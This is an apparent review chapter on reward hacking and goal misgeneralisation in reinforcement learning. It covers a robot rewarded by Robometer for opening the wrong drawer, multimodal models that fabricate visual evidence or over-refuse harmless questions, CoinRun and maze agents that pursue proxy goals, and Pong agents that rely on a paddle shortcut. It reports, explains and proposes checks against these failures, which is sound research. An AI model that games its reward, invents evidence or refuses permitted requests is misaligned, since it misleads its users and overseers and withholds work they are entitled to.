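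Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 stored episodes correctly. In the remaining episode, the robot opens the wrong drawer, and the model gives a score of 1 instead of 0. The model's average error is 0.001, but a policy that always opens the wrong drawer gets a score of 1 from the model and a true reward of 0, so its regret is as large as possible.

The average error weights each mistake by how often the behaviour occurs in the stored data, and training can make rare behaviour common. Fluri and colleagues also show that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution. In this example, an error below 0.001 would rule out a full-sized mistake about the wrong drawer. The error must be lower when the behaviour is rarer in the data, so no single threshold is safe for every dataset.

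The correlation that Lee and colleagues found is compatible with this theorem, because more accurate reward models may usually train better agents even though some accurate models train bad agents. They also measured performance by task success, which does not distinguish between different kinds of failure.

### More success and more wrong drawers

In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues found a case in which a reward model passed the accuracy test and success rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, and the upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

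The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by refining random noise in several steps. Before any training on a learned reward, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with PPO, using 5,040 episodes in each training run. At the end of each episode, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Other policies trained on different rewards, including the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table shows changes in percentage points.

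| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures both rose in all five training runs with Robometer. The wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the completion signal (95% interval ±3.8 points). The success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have had no reason to stop.

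Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at each step and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

The fault persisted when Luo and colleagues moved the policies to a physical robot without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained with the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the completion signal is imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points.

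### How the accuracy figure hid the fault

A common accuracy measure for reward models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the initial policy's runs, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure was high because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-object failures, or about 17%. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and Robometer separated those from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall value is a weighted average:

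$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues repeated the training with a different starting policy and drawer layout. Across the runs of this policy and its successors, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372). Its overall AUROC was still 0.813. The starting policy had already been trained on rewards from RoboReward and Robometer, which may have made its mistakes more likely to receive high scores from both.

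Robometer apparently recognised that a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the right one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its training had included videos paired with instructions for different tasks, but evidently this did not teach it to tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

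### Why both outcomes can grow

Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures an average of 0.61. A standard result about training with a KL penalty explains why training can make both more common, even though the successes score slightly higher.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces a run $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the score of that run. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ that give a high average score without moving too far from the old ones. It maximises

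$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Now define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

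$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every run by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

Suppose every success scores 0.80, every wrong-object failure 0.75 and every other failure 0.30. These scores are invented. The initial shares are 17%, 14% and 69%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multipliers are about 54.6, 42.5 and 4.5, and after rescaling the shares are about 51%, 32% and 17%. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow because they replace the low-scoring failures that made up most of the initial runs, though successes grow faster.

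The next table continues the example with stronger optimisation (a smaller $\beta$). The last two columns swap the top two scores, so wrong-object failures get 0.80 and successes get 0.75.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong object | Success, scores exchanged | Wrong object, scores exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
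| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. That overall average is about 0.45 in the example and was 0.32 in Robometer's real scores. Wrong-object failures scored far above it. Strong optimisation mostly favours the highest-scoring runs. If those are wrong-object failures, the success rate rises at first and then falls as optimisation increases, which is the Goodhart curve.

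Luo and colleagues used a simpler version of the drawer task, in which training only changed the choice among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, the success rate fell as wrong-object failures became dominant.

The formula is only an approximation for the main experiment, because PPO can create movements that the initial policy never made. The changes in outcomes still fit the explanation well. In the five Robometer training runs from the second policy, 302 evaluation runs went from other failures to successes, and 189 went from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from successes to wrong-object failures.

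### A check before training

The formula uses only the initial policy's runs, so developers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose running the policy once, labelling each outcome and scoring every run with the reward model. The reward is suspect if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the runs they could replace. In their studies, a single training session used 5,040 runs, while the check took between 120 and 512. For a physical robot, a person could label that many videos by hand.

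In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. But here the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. When the decoy was a similar red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in that position.

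With the target in the first position and a similar red decoy in the second, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. These stacks disappeared when the two cubes swapped places, and also when the target was in the first position and the agent trained with both red and blue decoys. This was again the predicted result, because Robometer distinguished the target from the blue cube much better than from the red one.

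The check was right in all nine main studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. Across 26 settings of the simpler version, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures. In the drawer settings with Robometer, the measured change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score for wrong-object failures and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

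The check relies on human judgement, because somebody has to think of the wrong outcome in advance and then decide which runs it could replace. When the cubes swapped places, stacks of the decoy probably still scored well above the average for all runs. Comparing them with every run would then have given a false alarm. Nine correct answers from two tasks are encouraging, but other tasks may not have such an obvious decoy.

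### Putting the other objects back

The same reasoning suggests removing the score that the robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, Luo and colleagues copied the final state and returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place. They then rendered the reward images again and gave them to Robometer. If the robot had been told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new images showed both drawers closed.

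With this reward, the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, results almost the same as those with the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

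Rendering the images a second time did not help by itself, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. Several simpler remedies also failed. Optimising more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also penalised successful runs, because the robot often nudged the other drawers. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting Robometer's score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

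Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also hides side effects, since a run that opens both drawers produces the same images as one that opens only the middle drawer. A designer who wants the robot to leave other objects alone would have to add a separate penalty. The method could also misjudge a task that requires the robot to move an obstacle the instruction does not mention.

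### When the answer is right and the evidence is invented

Judging from images causes related problems for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) gives an example in which a model answered a question about a chart correctly but invented the visual evidence for its answer. A reward that checks only the answer cannot distinguish this from a correct reading of the chart.

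Most of their measurements concern a different failure. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and many learned to refuse far too often. The simplest reward scored only the structure of a response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger AI model judged how often the trained models' responses were reward hacking:

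| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less often, unlike Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents. But the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse after reinforcement learning with the structure-only reward than before it.

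The evidence check increased hacking at every model size, because a model could pass it by mentioning objects it had not identified in the image. When Yao and colleagues used an AI judge to check the evidence in answers about charts, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but their comparison changes the type of question as well as the verifier. The AI judge also supplied part of the training reward for the charts and evaluated the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy it.

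## Why do agents pursue the wrong goal when the reward is right?

In the drawer experiments, the robot made mistakes because the reward model gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. But an agent can also pursue the wrong goal when every reward it receives is correct, as in the corridor where "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same return. Researchers have trained agents in video games with the same ambiguity to find out which goal they learn.

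### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues altered several Procgen games. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps, normally on 100,000 levels. The network received one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

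Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin probably had a slight influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

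Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. With 2% of levels randomized, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.2 of the 10 points on average, so a small difference in return was enough to change what the agent learned. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Both remedies require the designer to know which feature to vary, although methods such as minimax regret training are designed to find useful levels automatically.

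The second game was a maze in which the agent, a mouse, had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. To their surprise, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a fifth of the level was enough variation, so the amount an agent needs evidently depends on the game.

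In both games, the agent could follow either the appearance of an object or its position. In a second maze, position was no longer a clue, because the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in the training distinguished reaching lines from reaching yellow things, so the agent had learned the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to reach lines.

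The last game, Keys and Chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward and so lowered the discounted return. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already has.

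### The actor and the critic learn different things

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned the same wrong goal. They collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, and recorded the critic's predictions. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

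They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic's predictions should have stopped there or come back. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to head for the wall, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

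The actor and the critic share the layers that process the image, so they must use the same features differently, perhaps because they have different tasks. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and the wall is a good sign that the agent has survived the obstacles and will soon reach the coin. The actor only chooses an action, and in training it was nearly always best to keep moving right. Neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall.

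Because the actor and critic disagreed, a developer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such a disagreement could produce a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### What makes a wrong goal possible

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations. Otherwise the result is a capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it afterwards.

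Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they are little help in predicting when the failure will occur. They also imply that more varied training can cause the failure as well as prevent it. In CoinRun, varying the obstacles taught the agent to reach the end of any level, but because the coin was always at the end, the agent didn't learn to seek the coin itself.

Which goal the agent learns then depends on how easy each one is to learn. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features, or on features that the network and the training algorithm are biased towards. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more evidence about how to achieve it. For example, collecting keys is a denser goal than opening chests, because the agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest.

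Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power can earn more true reward by training on a proxy. Proxy goals can therefore help an agent learn the task, which makes them harder to avoid.

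In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order. Imitating the partner was the easier way to learn the order, because the agent could avoid penalties for its own mistakes. The agent also had to remember the order, because the partner sometimes disappeared partway through the episode.

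Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored much lower than a random policy would have. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it received its past rewards as part of its observations, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. But following the partner had always earned reward in training, and the agent had never needed to learn what to do when following led to penalties.

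When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one place. This capability failure did less damage than when the agent competently followed a bad guide. The example is also useful because the agent came from another project, whose developers were not trying to produce a wrong goal.

### Colour, shape and luck

The yellow gem result suggests that agents learn colours more easily than shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this by training over 1,000 agents and found a more complicated explanation (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

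They first noticed a problem with the original maze, which shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference would choose the gem in about 65% of trials if it went to the visible object when only one was visible and reached each object equally often otherwise. The original 89% is well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it seemed.

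Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 cells in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the levels the agent trains on. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line to the gem.

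An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid, or channel. With a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright | Bright |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright |
| Red line | Bright | Dark |
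| Green line | Dark | Bright |

An agent that learned to use the green channel cannot find a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that learned to use the red channel does the same when the line is green. Training rewards both methods equally, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. With the original textured backgrounds, the red and green tests had given different results, probably because the textures contained more of some colours than others.

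Brightness in a colour channel only partly explains which object an agent pursues. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel and prefers the line must be responding to something else, presumably shape. But shape did not produce a consistent preference in a similar test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible only in the red channel, then tested them with a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel. About half the agents went for the gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

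Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, differing only in their seed, some behaved unlike all the others. Exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random policy when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A developer who trains one agent therefore gets one of a range of possible goals, and testing a second agent trained the same way may reveal little about the first.

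### A score for every object

Brown and Young (2026) asked in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* whether such preferences follow a predictable pattern. They trained agents with PPO in mazes of 8 × 8 cells, using a network with the same filter sizes as the 2015 DQN. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red or blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring).

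The researchers trained 12 agents on a single goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal. This gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all. Each test maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first. The tests included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, so its choices might have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If object A has score $V_A$ and object B has score $V_B$, the agent should choose A with probability

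$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

An option that leads another by 200 points has a 76% chance of being chosen over it. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A should be chosen over C 91% of the time. If an agent often chose C over A instead, no set of scores could describe its choices.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's favourite in each of the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, excluding pairs that were nearly tied. This is an average over 298 agents, including the 108 and others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

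On average, shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, though neither brought any reward in the second stage.

When two consecutive goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red highly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape.

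### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how they change during training. The ten numbers form a list $w$. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape, and $S$ is a table that specifies how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it tends to confuse. With objects A and B in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches A first with probability

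$$\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training with one goal, the model raises the probability $p$ of reaching it. It also includes a term that favours some uncertainty, so that $p$ never reaches 1. It maximises

$$p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this objective is proportional to $1 - \tau v$, where $v$ is the goal's value, so learning stops when $v = 1/\tau$. If the value is already near $1/\tau$ at the start of a stage, the agent has little left to learn. When the stage ends, the value of any other object or feature $\phi'$ has changed by

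$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_{\text{start}}\right)\frac{\phi' \cdot M\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot M\phi_g}, \qquad M = SS^{T},$$

where $\phi_g$ is the goal and $v_{\text{start}}$ is its value at the start. The fraction measures how similar the network finds the two.

Brown and Young estimated $\tau$ at about 0.70, so training brings the goal's value up to about 1.43. Their estimates for $M$ give the following approximate feature values, if one ignores a small negative value that every feature has at the start:

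| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

In the third row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.60 because the agent already values red. Training has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red again, so the cross ends at 0.36, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained on the red cross alone. The diamond loses almost no value because the second stage gives the agent almost no evidence about it. Reversing the order leaves the cross with more than twice as much value.

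The model resembles Rescorla and Wagner's theory of animal learning, which predicts that an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. They compared its predictions with the agents' choices and with two baselines, one that treats every outcome as equally likely and one that gives every agent its own score for every object. The model closed about 79% of the gap between the baselines. A version that used only the last stage of training closed 59%, so the earlier stages clearly matter. But a version that used all the goals and ignored their order closed 78%. The order of training therefore accounts for little of the overall variation, although it can have a large effect on particular agents.

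A model fitted only to agents with one training goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than chance. This result is the most useful for developers because it suggests that low-compute experiments with single goals could give some warning about longer training. So far, the result applies only to one kind of network in one kind of maze.

### Why the colour and shape results differ

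Langosco and colleagues' agent relied more on colour than shape, while Brown and Young's relied more on shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify images by shape. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two studies also used convolutional networks.

The size of the objects probably explains some of the difference. In the largest of the original mazes, the line and the gem were each only one to four coloured pixels in the image the agent received, so the agent had almost no shape to learn. Brown and Young drew each object in a cell of 16 × 16 pixels. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made the shapes clearly visible, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

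A better explanation is that "colour" and "shape" are the wrong categories. Brown and Young's averages hide large differences between individual features. In their fitted model, crosses, rings and pluses have more influence than any colour, but red and blue have more influence than diamonds. In the table above, the agent trained on a red cross values the shape more, and the agent trained on a red diamond values the colour more. The real agents did the same. A yellow line may be like the red diamond, in that the network picks up its colour more easily than its shape.

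Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that agents trained identically except for the random seed can develop opposite preferences. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their results for any single one. Neither study is a sound basis for predicting whether a particular new agent will follow colour or shape.

### Do these agents have goals?

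All of these studies infer goals from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal and has only learned to press right when the way is clear and jump when it isn't.

The maze agents are harder to describe as following a simple habit. To reach the upper right corner, the mouse often has to go left or down to get around a wall, and every maze is different. If it only moved up and right, it would get stuck in the first dead end. The short description "it is trying to reach the corner" predicts its route through mazes it has never seen. The agents-and-devices calculation assigns a probability to this kind of description.

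Other details support the sceptic. The agent trained to collect keys chased the pictures of keys it already had, which makes sense if it had learned to approach anything that looks like a key, but not if it wanted as many keys as possible. Similarly, the CoinRun agent kept moving right after it had passed the wall, so its "goal" of moving right has no end point.

Brown and Young's agents choose consistently, which is compatible with both readings. If an agent is drawn to each object by the sum of its responses to the object's colour and shape, its choices will fit a single set of scores, because each object always has the same sum. The latent policy gradient model works this way and contains no plan or aim.

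Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. A capable agent trained on reward therefore need not come to want reward, although people often assume it will. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training reinforces recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, it has no particular motive to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to a reward in the past.

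Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not seek reward itself, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If reaching the only red object in a maze earns the reward, agents that seek red objects do just as well as agents that seek reward. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, with reward itself as another possible goal.

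Turner later limited the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. That covers most of the agents in this section. In PPO, the reward helps determine how training changes the actor, but Langosco and colleagues' actor never received the reward as an input. Shah and colleagues' agent did receive its past rewards, yet it kept following the bad guide as the penalties accumulated. This fits Turner's view, although one agent is weak support for a general claim.

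Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the essay that the argument may fail for more sophisticated systems. A system that understands the world well could ask which action will lead to reward. This would tend to earn more reward than simply trying to complete the task, so training would favour it. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would score most highly. Turner replied that he expects policies in the early and middle stages of training to consist of many heuristics, each active in certain situations, rather than of reasoning about one clear objective.

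Christiano's objection has little bearing on the agents in these experiments, because a network that maps one image of a maze to a direction probably cannot reason about how its rewards arise. For these agents, the choice between "goal" and "learned tendency" matters mainly for prediction. If the mouse is trying to reach the corner, we would expect it to find a way around a new kind of obstacle, whereas if it follows learned tendencies, we would expect it to fail when a familiar cue disappears. "Goal" works better for the maze agent, and "learned tendency" works better for the CoinRun agent at the permeable wall. Researchers have also edited a maze agent's network to find out which internal signals steer it, because observing behaviour alone cannot show this.

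## Do agents use the right parts of the image?

The maze agents went to the wrong place, but an agent can also do what its designers want, such as return a ball, while relying on the wrong part of the image. Its score stays high as long as that part keeps its usual relation to the task. Pong, one of the first games DQN learned, contains a cue of this kind.

### A paddle that gives away the ball

In Pong, the agent and the game each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The game moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the game's paddle. An agent can therefore use that paddle to work out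 the ball's height.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents do this by building agents whose decisions people can read. They call them Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. An ordinary deep agent uses one network to get from pixels to an action, whereas a SCoBot works in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
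2. It uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. It chooses an action from these numbers with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

The researchers train a small neural network with PPO and then convert it into the tree. In the game Skiing, one SCoBot turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

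The tree for Pong based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation is less convincing for SCoBots, which took object positions from the console's memory instead of the image.

A readable tree describes only the agent that uses it, so the researchers also tested ordinary deep agents. They made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. The SCoBots and the deep agents, all trained on normal Pong, fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network, had not revealed this problem because they marked the ball and both paddles as important.

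Hiding an object also makes the image unfamiliar. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent's paddle visible but holding it still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. This should make the game easier, since the opponent no longer gets into position early. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, up to 21. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests in which PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 when the paddle stood still, and DQN's from 19 to −15. Random play scored about −21.

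To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible paddle, mostly by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to return. The agents had therefore never needed the shortcut to earn the reward. But a person had to decide that the agent could do without the opponent's position, which is useful for aiming away from the paddle.

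Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment. "Shortcut" seems more accurate, because the agent may still be trying to return the ball but have the wrong information about the ball's position. Playing at random when the paddle disappears is a capability failure.

### What readable agents can and cannot do

After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots scored at least as well as deep agents on all nine Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues tried. The comparison somewhat favours SCoBots because they did not have to find the objects in the image. The researchers therefore simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels. Agents that used the same objects and relations but kept their neural network learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. Mazes are harder, since a list of objects does not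 easily describe which paths are open.

Reading the trees also revealed a fault unrelated to vision. In Kangaroo, the player should climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and punch. This was reward hacking and not a shortcut, because the agents were correctly pursuing the score. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the baby, and the SCoBots then completed the level.

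### Games made easier

To find out how many other games contain something like the Pong shortcut, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 changes to Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, holds the opponent's paddle still by resetting its height to the previous value.

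Blüml and colleagues tested agents on modified games, mostly choosing changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. Earlier researchers had often used harder versions, where the difficulty alone might explain a lower score. The study covered six kinds of deep agent: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that collects experience on many machines at once. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, about 39 days of continuous play. Across 32 changes to 17 games, every kind of agent did significantly worse overall.

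The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one change to each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 recorded minutes, then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Blüml and colleagues report both 128 and 134 participants. The figure of 128 is better supported, because they give it in both the description of the study and the detailed results, where they explain that 160 people finished and some were excluded. They give 134 only once, without explanation. With 128 participants, each game had only about 8.5 players on average.

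The table gives scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
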